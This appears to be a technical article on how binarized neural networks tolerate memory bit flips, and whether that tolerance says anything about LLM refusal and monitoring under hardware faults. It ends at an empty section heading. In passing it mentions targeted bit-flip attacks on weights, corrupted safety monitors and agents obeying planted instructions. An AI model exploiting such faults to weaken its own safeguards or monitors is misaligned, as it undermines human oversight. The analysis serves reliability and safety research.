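# Bit-flip tolerance in binarized neural networks and the safety behaviour of deployed AI

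## Binarized networks, stored weights and bit flips

A binarized neural network stores each of its weights as a single bit, while most networks use 8, 16 or 32 bits per weight. Engineers want such networks mainly because they save memory and energy, but they also tolerate errors in their stored weights well. When Hirtzlin, Bocquet and colleagues (2019), in *Outstanding Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks*, flipped a noticeable share of the stored bits at random, their simulated networks still classified most test images correctly.

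Language models, and the agents that companies build on them, also run on imperfect hardware. Developers train them to decline dangerous requests and resist manipulation. If a neural network can keep working after some of its bits flip, perhaps these safety behaviours survive too. Judging that inference requires knowing how memory stores a network, what can go wrong there, and exactly what the experiments on binarized networks tested.

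### Weights and number formats

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron receives a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. It then applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. They normally stay fixed after training, and they store nearly everything the network has learned, including a language model's tendency to refuse certain requests.

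Memory holds only 0s and 1s, so each weight needs a number format, a rule for writing a number in bits. Language models commonly use 16-bit floating point, which is scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits gives the exponent (the power of two), and the rest give the fraction (the digits multiplied by that power). The two common versions are float16, which has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and bfloat16, which has eight and seven. Bfloat16 therefore covers a far wider range of sizes with less precision.

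An 8-bit integer format stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, and a scale shared by many weights converts it back to the original range. The top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. A one-bit format keeps only the weight's sign. Quantization means converting a network to a format with fewer bits per weight than it had in training. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.4 gigabytes at one bit.

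The table shows the weight 0.5 in each format and its value after the most damaging bit flips. The integer row assumes a scale of 1/128.

| Format | Bits stored for 0.5 | Value after the worst single flip |
|---|---|---|
| Bfloat16 | 0 01111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Float16 | 0 01110 0000000000 | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer | 01000000 | −0.5 |
| One bit | 1 (read as +1) | −1 |

The bfloat16 example comes from *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025). In both floating-point rows, the error comes from a flip in the top exponent bit.

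The one-bit row loses the magnitude of the weights before any fault occurs, since 0.5 and 0.01 both become +1. Some designs recover part of this information by multiplying a group of binary weights by a shared scaling factor, which the survey *Neural Network Quantization for Efficient Inference* (2021) describes as an ordinary floating-point number.

### How a binarized neuron computes

Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, applied the one-bit format to both the weights and the activations, the signals that pass from one layer to the next. Their usual rule turns any number that is zero or greater into +1 and any negative number into −1. During training the computer keeps a real-valued copy of every weight. It computes with the signs but adjusts the copies, which can accumulate small corrections that a single bit could not record. After training the copies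 can be discarded, and the network takes up 1/32 of the memory of a 32-bit one. Binarizing reduced accuracy modestly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the better of their two binarized networks misclassified 10.15 percent of the test images, against 7.62 percent for the best full-precision network in their comparison.

When inputs and weights are all +1 or −1, the neuron no longer has to multiply. Memory stores −1 as 0 and +1 as 1. The product of two such values is +1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ. XNOR, a logic operation that takes very little computation, gives the same result in stored form, outputting 1 for two equal bits and 0 for two unequal ones. The neuron therefore compares each input bit with its weight bit and counts the matches, an operation called popcount.

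Take a neuron with nine inputs:

- input bits: 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1
- weight bits: 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 0

Six positions match and three do not. Each match adds 1 to the ordinary sum and each mismatch subtracts 1, so the sum is 6 − 3 = 3. In general, c matches among n inputs give a sum of 2c − n. The neuron outputs +1 if this sum exceeds a threshold T, and −1 otherwise. With T = 0, the neuron in the example outputs +1.

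The threshold comes from batch normalization, a training step that rescales each neuron's sum s using its mean μ and standard deviation σ, then applies two learned numbers, ψ and η. The result, ψ(s − μ)/σ + η, changes sign at s = μ − ση/ψ. Only the sign matters, so the finished network can replace this step with a single comparison of s against that value, as in *HW/SW Codesign for Robust and Efficient Binarized SNNs by Capacitor Minimization* (2023). Hirtzlin and colleagues use an equivalent test that compares the raw count with a threshold, which moves the threshold from T to (T + n)/2. In both forms, each neuron's threshold is an ordinary number, so even a binarized network stores some values that are not single bits.

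The first and last layers also differ from the others. Image pixels are usually 8-bit numbers, so Courbariaux and colleagues run the XNOR-and-count step once for each bit position and weight the results by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. The last layer has no threshold. As *Stochastic Computing for Hardware Implementation of Binarized Neural Networks* (2019) explains, the network picks the class whose neuron has the highest count.

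Language models can also use one-bit weights. Current language models are transformers, which are built largely from big matrices of weights. A binary-weight transformer stores those matrices at one bit per weight but usually keeps its activations at higher precision. XNOR does not work on such activations, so the hardware adds or subtracts each one according to its weight bit.

### Bit flips and the bit error rate

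A bit flip is an unintended change of a stored 0 to a 1, or of a 1 to a 0. In the nine-input neuron above, flipping one weight bit turns a match into a mismatch, or the reverse, and changes the sum by 2.

The bit error rate is the fraction of stored bits that are wrong, or the chance that any one bit is wrong. Researchers study its effect by fault injection, which means changing bits in a test copy of a network and comparing its behaviour with that of the intact one. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) sets out the usual method, in which every bit of every weight has the same probability p of flipping. The same bit error rate affects a larger share of the weights when each weight has more bits. At a rate of 0.1 percent, errors affect 0.1 percent of the one-bit weights in a binarized network, but about 1.6 percent of the weights in a network with 16-bit weights.

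Most such models also assume that bits fail independently. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in the mathematics of *From Arithmetic to Logic* and call it a first-order abstraction, suitable for isolated upsets. Real memory also has cells stuck at one value, failures along a whole line of cells, and bursts that hit several neighbouring bits at once.

### Kinds of fault

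How long an error lasts depends on where it occurs. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) inject faults into three language models and separate flips in stored weights from flips in the intermediate results of a calculation. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the same stored weights each time. An error in a calculation occurs in one pass through the network, and the next pass starts from sound weights, though the error can still do lasting harm if it changes a token or corrupts the model's working record of the conversation. An error in a stored weight carries over to every later pass that uses that weight.

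The difference is larger for agents, which call a language model many times while working through a task with tools such as a browser or an email account. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) therefore leave the same corrupted weight in place for the agent's entire run.

Loading a fresh copy of the weights corrects a wrong value in a healthy memory cell, but it does not repair a faulty cell. *BERRY* (2023), a study of low-voltage hardware for autonomous machines, reports that errors caused by low supply voltage stay in the same places through repeated reads and writes as long as the voltage does not change.

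*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) lists deliberate attacks alongside hardware degradation and cosmic radiation as sources of corrupted weights. Attacks and random faults both change bits in memory, but random faults land by chance, while an attacker can look for the few bits whose change does the most harm. A network's average performance under random faults therefore does not indicate how well it would withstand an attack.

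### Natural causes

Radiation is the classic cause of bit flips. A high-energy particle can change the content of a memory cell without damaging the cell, which engineers call a soft error. Sun and colleagues also list electromagnetic interference, shrinking transistors and low-voltage operation as causes.

Memory is sometimes run at low voltage deliberately, to save energy. But every memory has a minimum voltage for reliable operation, and as the voltage drops below it, the probability that a cell fails rises exponentially. The failing cells are in fixed positions on any one chip, but the positions differ from chip to chip, so *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* treats them as random. Flips from 1 to 0 and flips from 0 to 1 may occur at different rates.

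Some newer types of memory have imperfect cells from the start. Resistive memory, which Hirtzlin and colleagues studied, represents a bit by a high or a low electrical resistance. Cells vary, and if the two ranges of resistance overlap, some bits are misread. In their measurements, programming a cell with 120 to 150 picojoules of energy kept the bit error rate below one in a million. Using 4 to 5 picojoules saved most of that energy and wore the cells out far more slowly, but the bit error rate was 3.3 percent. A network that tolerates such errors can run on memory that takes less energy to program and lasts longer. Researchers originally tested binarized networks with flipped bits for this reason, not to study safety behaviour.

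### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code stores extra bits alongside the data so that the memory can detect some errors and repair a smaller number of them. The simplest version adds one bit that records whether the number of 1s in a word, a fixed-size block of memory, is odd or even. After a single flip, the data and the extra bit no longer match, so the memory can detect the error but not locate it. With several check bits, each covering a different selection of the data bits, the memory can also locate the wrong bit and flip it back.

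A common type of error-correcting code can repair one wrong bit per word, but not two. Sun and colleagues assume that the graphics processors (GPUs) running language models have this protection, so their memory tests flip two bits of one weight. Huang and colleagues flip single bits in most of their tests, noting that not every GPU or on-chip memory has full protection. Small devices often have weaker protection than servers, because strong codes use energy and chip area.

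Single-bit repair also fails more often as the bit error rate rises. If errors are independent, about one 64-bit word in 50,000 contains two or more wrong bits at an error rate of 0.01 percent, and about 13 in 100 do at 1 percent.

### From image accuracy to safety behaviour

A model refuses when it declines to carry out a harmful request. A monitor is a separate classifier or measurement that flags harmful or abnormal inputs, outputs or actions. It provides a second defence when the model does not refuse. Many monitors are neural networks with their own stored weights, so a hardware fault can corrupt them too.

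The accuracy of binarized networks under random bit flips supports conclusions about the reliability of refusal, resistance to manipulation and monitoring in deployed systems only if four assumptions hold.

1. The deployed system uses the same number format. The tested networks kept their weights, and nearly all their internal signals, in single bits.
2. It suffers the same kind of fault. The tests flipped randomly placed bits in stored weights, at a set rate, and left the calculations themselves intact.
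3. It does the same kind of task. Hirtzlin and colleagues had their networks sort images of handwritten digits and small photographs into ten classes, and Sun and colleagues observe that the wider belief in neural networks' resilience to random faults also comes mainly from classification.
4. People judge it by the same measure. For the binarized networks that measure was the share of test images classified correctly. Rubey and colleagues, by contrast, record whether an agent completes its task separately from whether it obeys instructions planted by an attacker or takes a harmful action.

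## How much random error binarized networks tolerate

Hirtzlin and colleagues began with binarized networks trained in the usual way and flipped weights only after training was complete.

Their first network classified the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard dataset of small, mostly black-and-white images. It had two hidden layers of 4,096 neurons each and misclassified 1.6 percent of the test images with its weights intact. Flipping 0.1 percent of the weights made no difference, and flipping 1 percent raised that to only 1.8 percent. Digits are easy to classify, so they repeated the test on the photographs of CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across an image to pick out local patterns. Accuracy was 87.6 percent without errors, 87.4 percent at a bit error rate of 0.1 percent, and 86.9 percent at 1 percent.

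### Harder tasks

Later in 2019, the group added ImageNet, a collection of colour photographs in 1,000 classes, to its tests. In *Implementing Binarized Neural Networks with Magnetoresistive RAM without Error Correction*, Hirtzlin, Penkovsky and colleagues (2019) tested a binarized version of AlexNet, an older convolutional network. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels. They ran each simulation five times and averaged the results.

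Photographs contain a lot of repeated information, and the group's next study included a task with less of it. In *Digital Biologically Plausible Implementation of Binarized Neural Networks*, Hirtzlin, Bocquet and colleagues (2020) trained a network to detect misplaced electrodes from three-second, twelve-electrode heart recordings.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The CIFAR-10 figures come from the first study, the MNIST and ImageNet figures from the second, and the heart-signal figures from the third.

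| Task | No errors | 0.1 percent of weights wrong | 1 percent of weights wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.3 | almost unchanged | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 87.6 | 87.4 | 86.9 |
| ImageNet photographs, top-5 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| Misplaced heart electrodes | 82.1 | 78.7 | 68.4 |

Networks lose more percentage points of accuracy on the harder image tasks. The pattern is weaker relative to the number of wrong answers each network already gave. At a bit error rate of 1 percent, wrong answers rose by roughly 10 percent on MNIST and about 6 percent on ImageNet.

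The heart-signal network was the clear exception. It lost 3.4 points at an error rate that hardly affected the others, and nearly 14 points at 1 percent. Its task was a yes-or-no question, where guessing gets about half the answers right if the two cases are equally common. The study suggests that heart signals probably carry much less redundant information than images. But the network was also small, with 64 filters in each convolutional layer, compared with 384 to 1,536 in the second study's CIFAR-10 network, and the experiment did not test the two explanations separately. Either way, one-bit weights do not guarantee the near-immunity that some networks showed on some tasks at an error rate of 0.1 percent.

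### Training with errors present

At much higher error rates, networks trained in the ordinary way become inaccurate. With 15 percent of the weights wrong, the CIFAR-10 network in the first study classified 62.2 percent of its test images correctly, and the MNIST network classified only 30.4 percent of its own correctly.

Hirtzlin and colleagues then retrained both networks with errors included. At each training step, they flipped a random share of the binary weights and used the damaged weights both to calculate the network's answers and to work out how to correct it. The errors in the later test fell in different places from those in training, so the networks learned to cope with a certain rate of error rather than just adapting to the defects of one chip.

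This raised accuracy to 81.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 95.9 percent on MNIST when 15 percent of the weights were wrong. The CIFAR-10 result was still about six points below the undamaged network's accuracy. Error rates of up to 4 percent no longer affected accuracy on CIFAR-10.

MNIST networks trained this way work best when the error rate in use matches the rate in training, and they get worse if the errors disappear. This happens because of the neurons' thresholds. Suppose the intact weights of a neuron give a sum of s. Flipping a weight reverses the sign of its contribution, so if each weight flips with probability p, the sum shrinks on average to (1 − 2p)s, which is 0.4s at p = 0.3.

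MNIST images all have large areas of plain background, so a neuron in the first layer may get similar sums from very different digits. Suppose the sums lie between 170 and 230. If 30 percent of the weights are wrong during training, the sums fall to between 68 and 92 on average, and training might set the threshold at 80, which separates some images from others. Without the errors, every sum is at least 170, so the neuron outputs +1 for every image and no longer helps to tell the digits apart.

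In an MNIST network trained with 30 percent errors, 48 percent of the first-layer neurons gave the same output for every image once the errors were removed, compared with 13 percent with the errors in place. The CIFAR-10 network did not have this problem, because its images vary much more in colour and flips barely changed the neurons' average counts. Running it with fewer errors than in training therefore did no harm.

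For some tasks, then, engineers need to know roughly how many errors to expect, and the rate may change. Yayla, Buschjäger and colleagues (2021) studied ferroelectric memory, another candidate for storing binary weights, in *FeFET-based Binarized Neural Networks Under Temperature-dependent Bit Errors*. They found that its bit error rate changes with temperature while the device is running.

There is some evidence from physical hardware that training with errors helps a network tolerate them. *Magnetoresistive RAM for error resilient XNOR-Nets* (2019) describes an earlier experiment by Yang and Murmann, who trained and tested a three-layer MNIST network using memory at reduced voltage. Training with the resulting errors made the network more accurate when it was tested under similar conditions.

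The results at 4 and 15 percent apply only to networks whose developers prepared them for bit errors. For a network trained in the ordinary way, the results at 0.1 and 1 percent are the relevant ones.

### The energy saved by accepting errors

Hirtzlin and colleagues also measured a programming setting for resistive memory between the strongest and weakest, which used 11 to 14 picojoules and gave a bit error rate of just under 0.01 percent. An ordinarily trained binarized network can use this setting with no loss of accuracy. Programming takes about one-eleventh as much energy as at the strongest setting, and the cells survive more than 10,000 rewrites instead of about 100.

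A network trained with errors can use even the weakest setting, which cuts the programming energy by a factor of 30. The setting's error rate is 3.3 percent, below the 4 percent that the CIFAR-10 network tolerated.

The second study looked at magnetic memory, where each cell contains two tiny magnets that point in the same direction or in opposite directions. A pulse of current reverses one of them, but the time this takes varies at random, so a shorter pulse saves energy but fails more often. Commercial manufacturers typically aim for one wrong bit in a million and add an error-correcting code. Hirtzlin and colleagues simulated the circuit and found that a binarized network could do without the code and use about half the programming energy, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

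These savings occur when the chip writes its weights, which a finished network may need to do only once. Lowering the memory's supply voltage saves energy every time the network runs, and several groups have built chips to test how low the voltage can go.

### Measurements on chips

Yang, Bankman and colleagues (2018) lowered the memory voltage in a processor for a nine-layer binarized CIFAR-10 network. Memory energy fell by a factor of 3.12, while accuracy stayed at about 99 percent of its normal value. They also found that separate voltages for weights and activations would save more energy.

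Di Mauro, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Always-On 674uW @ 4GOP/s Error Resilient Binary Neural Networks*, measured memory errors on their own chip. A test program filled 448 kilobytes of memory with pseudo-random patterns, read them back and counted the wrong bits, 1,800 times at each voltage. Above 0.6 volts it found no errors. Below that, the error rate rose, reaching 1 percent at the lowest voltage where the memory still worked.

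They then simulated binarized CIFAR-10 networks at different error rates, 100 times each, with errors in the input images and activations as well as the weights. The network designed for the chip was 85.6 percent accurate without errors. The body of the paper reports that accuracy dropped by less than 4 percent at a bit error rate of 0.01 percent, and by 7 percent at 0.1 percent. The second figure conflicts with the abstract, which says the chip keeps more than 99 percent of its normal accuracy at an error rate of about 0.1 percent.

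If the 7 percent figure is right, this network was far more sensitive than the CIFAR-10 network of Hirtzlin and colleagues, which lost 0.2 points at the same rate. Errors in the activations may explain part of the difference. Size may explain another part, because a larger network has more neurons that can make up for a faulty one. The chip's network takes up only 312 kilobytes, while the convolutional layers of the CIFAR-10 network alone contain about 21 million binary weights, or 2.7 megabytes, based on the layer sizes given in the magnetic-memory study.

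Di Mauro and colleagues also stored the neurons' thresholds and the program that controls the chip in a bulkier type of memory that made no errors at any voltage they tested. They warn that a single wrong bit in a program instruction could make the whole system fail. Their accuracy figures therefore apply to a network with errors in its weights and signals, running on a chip that otherwise works correctly.

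Storing each weight in a pair of cells with opposite states also reduces errors. In a 2020 study, Hirtzlin and colleagues built an array of 2,048 resistive cells that works this way. To read a weight, the circuit checks which cell in the pair has the lower resistance. In one test, the pairs had a bit error rate of 0.2 percent, where single cells would have had 1.2 percent. With an ideal reading circuit, pairs would remove about as many errors as a common error-correcting code that uses the same amount of memory, without needing a decoding circuit.

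In *Powering AI at the edge*, Jebali, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) scaled this design up to 32,768 cells and powered the chip directly from a small solar cell. As the light dimmed, the voltage fell and the chip misread more of its weights. When they measured the chip while running it from a laboratory power supply, errors affected only neurons whose count was within five of the threshold.

The chip was too small for a full image classifier, so the researchers used the measured error rates in simulations of larger networks. In the dimmest light, MNIST accuracy was 96.5 percent, compared with 97.2 percent for error-free software. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell much further, from 86.6 to 73.4 percent. The researchers explain that the CIFAR-10 classes differ in subtler ways, which leaves more neurons close to their thresholds.

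Most of the images the networks got wrong were unusual examples near the edge of their class, especially on MNIST. Average accuracy does not show this, because a small overall loss can fall mainly on borderline cases.

Almost every error that appeared when the chip ran at 33 megahertz also appeared at 66 megahertz, which is a reason for caution about the usual simulations. Jebali and colleagues conclude that particular badly programmed cells probably caused the errors. Rerunning such a chip on the same input is a poor way to catch a mistake, because the mistake would tend to recur.

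In *PiC-BNN*, Harary, Sharoni and colleagues (2026) built a chip that stores even the neurons' thresholds as single bits. To add 12 to a neuron's sum, for example, the chip uses twelve extra cells that always match. It runs the last layer 33 times with slightly different settings and takes a majority vote. On MNIST the chip matched the software version's accuracy of 95.2 percent, but on a set of 20 hand gestures it reached 93.5 percent, compared with 99 percent in software. The team did not vary the error rate, so these results do not show how much error the chip can tolerate, and the gap on the gesture set may not be due to faulty bits.

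### Errors that occur together

Most of the simulations scatter errors evenly over the weights. Di Mauro and colleagues also tried recurring patterns of errors and found no significant difference in accuracy. But larger clusters of errors can do much more harm.

Miura and Sawahata (2025), in *Analyzing the Impact of Weight Faults on Recognition Accuracy*, simulated faults that force whole rows of weights to a single value. In the first layer of their binarized MNIST network, each of the 784 rows contains all the weights for one pixel of the image. The network was 97.06 percent accurate without faults. Its accuracy averaged 95.07 percent over five trials with faults in 100 randomly chosen rows, and 86.22 percent with faults in 100 neighbouring rows.

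Both cases had the same number of faulty rows. But neighbouring rows belong to neighbouring pixels, so the second kind of fault damages one whole region of the image. The result also depended heavily on which region was damaged, ranging from 81.72 to 89.96 percent across the five trials. An average over five trials, which the two later Hirtzlin studies also report, is a poor guide to the worst case.

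A similar network with ordinary real-valued weights did worse, with accuracy falling from 97.53 to 79.29 percent under neighbouring faults. The comparison slightly favours the binarized network, because about half of its weights already have the value the fault forces on them, while nearly all real-valued weights change. Miura and Sawahata allowed for this by dividing the loss of accuracy by the share of weights that changed, and the binarized network still did better.

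Faults in the last layer had a different effect. Each column of weights there belongs to one digit, and each faulty column lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Miura and Sawahata think the network could no longer recognise that column's digit but still recognised the others. The weights in this layer were real numbers, so the result does not concern binary weights as such, but it shows that a fault in one place can remove one ability and leave the rest of the network working.

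### Binary-weight versions of BERT

*Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on language. The tests used two binary-weight versions of BERT, a transformer, to assign each text to one of two classes.

Gao and colleagues tested the first model, BinaryBERT, on classifying whether an answer belongs to a question, using 5,461 pairs from the QNLI dataset. They tested the second, BIT, on classifying sentences as positive or negative, using about 1,800 sentences from the SST-2 dataset. They flipped weights at random throughout both models, at rates of up to 10 percent, and averaged five trials at each rate. They chose 10 percent as the maximum because earlier measurements had found such error rates in memory at very low voltage.

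The tested versions differ in the number of bits per activation. The table gives accuracy in percent. For BIT, the figures at 10 percent are the error-free accuracy minus the reported losses.

| Model | Bits per activation | No errors | 10 percent of weights wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryBERT | 8 | 91.2 | 50 |
| BinaryBERT | 4 | 90.6 | 66 |
| BIT | 8 | 90 | 78 |
| BIT | 4 | 90 | 83 |
| BIT | 1 | 85 | about 81 |

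BinaryBERT's accuracy began to fall noticeably only when the error rate exceeded 2 percent with 8-bit activations, or 5 percent with 4-bit activations. At an error rate of 10 percent, the 8-bit version was no better than guessing.

In both models, more precise activations made the network more sensitive to errors. Bacellar and colleagues point out that a flip changes a binary weight by the same amount wherever it occurs. Its effect on the next layer, however, depends on the activations. A one-bit activation stays the same unless the error pushes the neuron's sum across its threshold. An 8-bit activation can also pass on smaller changes.

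The two BinaryBERT versions are hard to compare because they also round their activations by different rules. The 8-bit version sets the size of its rounding steps from the largest value present, while the 4-bit version learns the step size in training. BIT uses the same rule for both precisions, and its 8-bit version still lost 12 points of accuracy, compared with 7 for its 4-bit version, so precision itself is a likely cause. This matters for larger binary-weight language models because their activations usually have higher precision, as in the more fragile 8-bit versions.

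Errors did the most harm in the first weight matrix of a transformer layer's feed-forward block, which expands the signal before a second matrix compresses it. More than two-thirds of the first matrix's outputs are normally negative, and the next step sets negative values to zero. Errors turn some of these negative outputs positive, which creates signals where there should be none, and make other signals disappear.

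The thresholds of 2 and 5 percent can't be compared directly with the results for photographs, although they look better, because the tasks are too different. The text classifiers choose between two classes, while the ImageNet network chooses among 1,000. They also make only one decision per text, whereas a language model writing an answer can carry an early mistake into later tokens.

The tests also left the matrices' floating-point scaling factors untouched, because Gao and colleagues assume the hardware stores them separately and without errors. Protecting them would add little overhead because there are very few of them. Without protection, one wrong exponent bit could multiply the effect of an entire matrix by an enormous number.

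### Protecting the most important weights

Gao and colleagues also looked for a low-overhead way to make the models withstand an error rate of 10 percent. They first estimated how much flipping each weight would change the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are on the task. They then ranked the weights by this estimate and ran a search to decide how much protection each matrix should get.

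If the top 5 percent of weights were free of errors, the one-bit version of BIT would recover almost all its accuracy. The 8-bit version of BinaryBERT would gain 28 points, rising from chance accuracy to about 78 percent. Protecting 20 percent of the weights would bring BinaryBERT to about 87 percent.

This ranking identifies the weights that matter for one particular task, either matching answers to questions or recognising positive sentences. A different task could depend on different weights, so a developer who ranked weights only by their effect on general accuracy would not know whether the protected set included the weights that another behaviour depends on.

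The important weights are scattered across each matrix, and storing their positions would take extra memory. Gao and colleagues avoid this by rearranging the matrices. A transformer gives the same output if one swaps matching rows and columns in two connected matrices, so they can move most of the important weights into the first few rows or columns and protect those. In most cases, the rearranged model kept more than 99 percent of the accuracy it would have had if they had protected exactly the important weights.

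One way to protect important weights is to store three copies of each and take a majority vote. If each copy independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. The researchers compared this with a simple error-correcting code for the whole model, which adds three check bits to every four weights and can correct one error in each resulting group of seven bits. At the same error rate, about 15 percent of these groups contain two or more errors, so the code often fails.

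For BinaryBERT with 4-bit activations, storing three copies of the most important 10 percent of weights worked as well as applying a simple error-correcting code to the whole model, and needed 20 percent more memory instead of 75 percent. For BIT, the simple code was usually better than triple copies. A more elaborate code, applied only to the important weights, did better still for the memory it added. With 5 percent of the weights protected, it needed 7.5 percent more memory and gave BinaryBERT significantly higher accuracy than the simple code did.

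## Why binary weights limit the damage of a flip

A flip always changes a binary weight by 2, but the change to an integer or floating-point weight depends on which bit flips. Bacellar and colleagues used this difference to derive formulas for the average error in a neuron's sum, then tested the formulas' implications on small networks.

### The average error in one neuron

We assume that each binary weight in a neuron's sum y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ flips independently with probability p. Flipping wᵢ changes the sum by −2wᵢxᵢ.

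On average, then, possible flips of weight i change the sum by −2pwᵢxᵢ, and possible flips across all the weights change it by −2py. This is the shrinkage already seen in the MNIST networks that Hirtzlin and colleagues trained with errors.

The actual change varies around this average, because the flips land on different weights each time. For one weight, the variance (the mean squared distance from the average) is 4pxᵢ² − 4p²xᵢ², or 4p(1 − p)xᵢ². Variances of independent errors add up, which gives 4p(1 − p)‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the average error. If y′ is the sum after the flips, then:

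E[(y′ − y)²] = 4p(1 − p)‖x‖² + 4p²y²

The first term is random scatter. Some flips raise the sum and others lower it, so they partly cancel, and the typical size of the scatter grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. The second term, the steady pull towards zero, is usually much smaller at low error rates because it contains p² instead of p.

### Why the margin matters

Suppose a neuron has 1,024 inputs of +1 or −1, its threshold is zero, and 1 percent of its weights, about ten, flip. The resulting change in the neuron's sum has a variance of 4 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,024, or about 40.6, which is a standard deviation of about 6.4. The flips also reduce the sum by 2 percent on average.

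If the sum was 50, it falls to 49 on average, which is more than seven standard deviations from zero, and the chance that it changes sign is less than one in a billion. If the sum was 6, it falls to 5.88, which is less than one standard deviation from zero, and the chance of a sign change is about 18 percent by a bell-curve approximation.

The disturbance is the same for both neurons, but their margins differ. A neuron's margin is the distance between its sum and the threshold. One-bit weights limit the size of the disturbance, but the neuron's output is safe only if its margin is larger than the disturbance.

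### Integer and floating-point weights

For integers of B bits, Bacellar and colleagues obtain a first term of p(1 − p) × (4ᴮ − 1)/3 × ‖x‖². With 8-bit weights, the factor (4ᴮ − 1)/3 is 21,845, and the top bit accounts for three-quarters of that. The corresponding factor for binary weights is 4.

But these two factors are in different units, because the integers run from −128 to 127. Dividing the integers by 128 puts both formats on the same scale and reduces the integer factor to 1.33, which is less than the binary factor of 4. Binary weights can still have a smaller error relative to the sum, because every binary weight has the full size of 1, which makes the sum large. Trained integer weights tend to cluster near zero. If their typical size is a quarter of the maximum, the squared error relative to the squared sum is about five times as large as with binary weights. If they filled the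 range evenly, the two formats would be about equal.

The advantage of binary weights over integers therefore depends on how a network uses its range. After rescaling, the factor is about 1.3 for both four-bit and eight-bit integers. Yayla and Kumar (2026) likewise warn in *MCEL* that fewer bits do not necessarily make an integer network more tolerant, because the steps between neighbouring values become larger.

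By contrast, a flip in the exponent of a floating-point weight multiplies the weight. As in the bfloat16 example, flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight smaller than 1 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. The mean squared error contains the square of that factor times p, so it is enormous even when p is tiny. This average is a poor guide to a typical flip, because most flips land in the fraction bits and do little harm, while an occasional one makes a weight so large that it overwhelms everything else in the network.

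Integer networks can fail this way too if they store a shared scale in floating point. A layer with 200,000 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit offset has about 1.6 million bits, and only 40 of them belong to the scale and offset. Random flips rarely hit those 40 bits, but a hit distorts every weight in the layer.

### Tests on small networks

Bacellar and colleagues tested neural networks on tasks from MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite for low-power devices. The networks classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, recognised spoken keywords, and detected anomalies in machine sounds. The basic network had one hidden layer of 256 neurons, 32-bit floating-point weights, and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The researchers varied one feature at a time and tried about 100 random fault patterns at each error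 rate.

With 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point weights, accuracy fell to the level of guessing at an error rate of about 0.001 percent. This is unsurprising given the formulas, because the MNIST version has about 203,000 weights, so on average about two top exponent bits flip at that rate.

With one-bit weights, the network stayed usable up to a bit-flip rate of about 0.1 percent, at which the floating-point networks had lost roughly 62 percent in accuracy. That is a hundredfold improvement, but Hirtzlin and colleagues still found only small losses on digits and photographs at 1 percent. Their MNIST network had 8,192 hidden neurons instead of 256, which may explain part of the gap.

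Networks with ReLU activations failed first as the error rate rose, and networks with sign activations, which output only two values, failed last. ReLU passes on a large positive error in full, whereas an error of any size can only flip the output of a sign function. The expected error for a sign function is the probability that the sum crosses the threshold, which depends on the margin between the two.

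Networks became steadily less robust as their depth increased from one layer to six. In Bacellar and colleagues' simplified model, each layer multiplies the squared error it receives by a fixed gain and adds new error, ν. With a gain of one-half, the total never exceeds 2ν. After six layers, it reaches 6ν with a gain of 1 and 63ν with a gain of 2.

Binary weights alone do not keep the gain low. In a wide network with random binary weights and sign activations, flipping 1 percent of the weights changes about 6 percent of the first layer's outputs. A wrong input has the same effect as a wrong weight, so the share of changed outputs rises to about 17 percent in the second layer and 28 percent in the third. Trained binarized networks tolerate flips much better, so their tolerance must also depend on how training changes their margins and on how redundant their neurons are.

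Zero inputs and removed connections add nothing to the error. In comparisons at equal total storage, sparse networks with at least 90 percent of their connections removed consistently withstood more errors than dense ones.

At an error rate of 0.001 percent, an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40 percent in accuracy, while one with 64 remained robust. Bacellar and colleagues attribute this to average errors that build up as a neuron gains inputs. But these were floating-point networks, and the wider one has 16 times as many weights. At that error rate, it averages about eight flips in top exponent bits per trial, compared with one every two trials for the narrow network, which may be enough to explain the difference. In the binary formula, the average error is a fraction 2p of the sum, however many inputs the neuron has. The result therefore gives no reason to expect wide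 binarized networks to be fragile.

The researchers also compared standard convolutional networks with networks built from lookup tables. A lookup-table neuron takes a few input bits and reads its output from a stored list with one entry for each combination. With six inputs the list has 64 entries, and a flip in one entry affects the output only when its combination occurs. At an error rate of 1 percent, the floating-point networks had already fallen to chance accuracy, and the binarized one did so at a slightly higher rate. The accuracy of the lookup-table networks fell by only 2 percent at an error rate of 10 percent, and by 8 percent at 20 percent. Nobody has yet shown that such tables can replace a whole transformer.

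### Counting the flips a neuron survives

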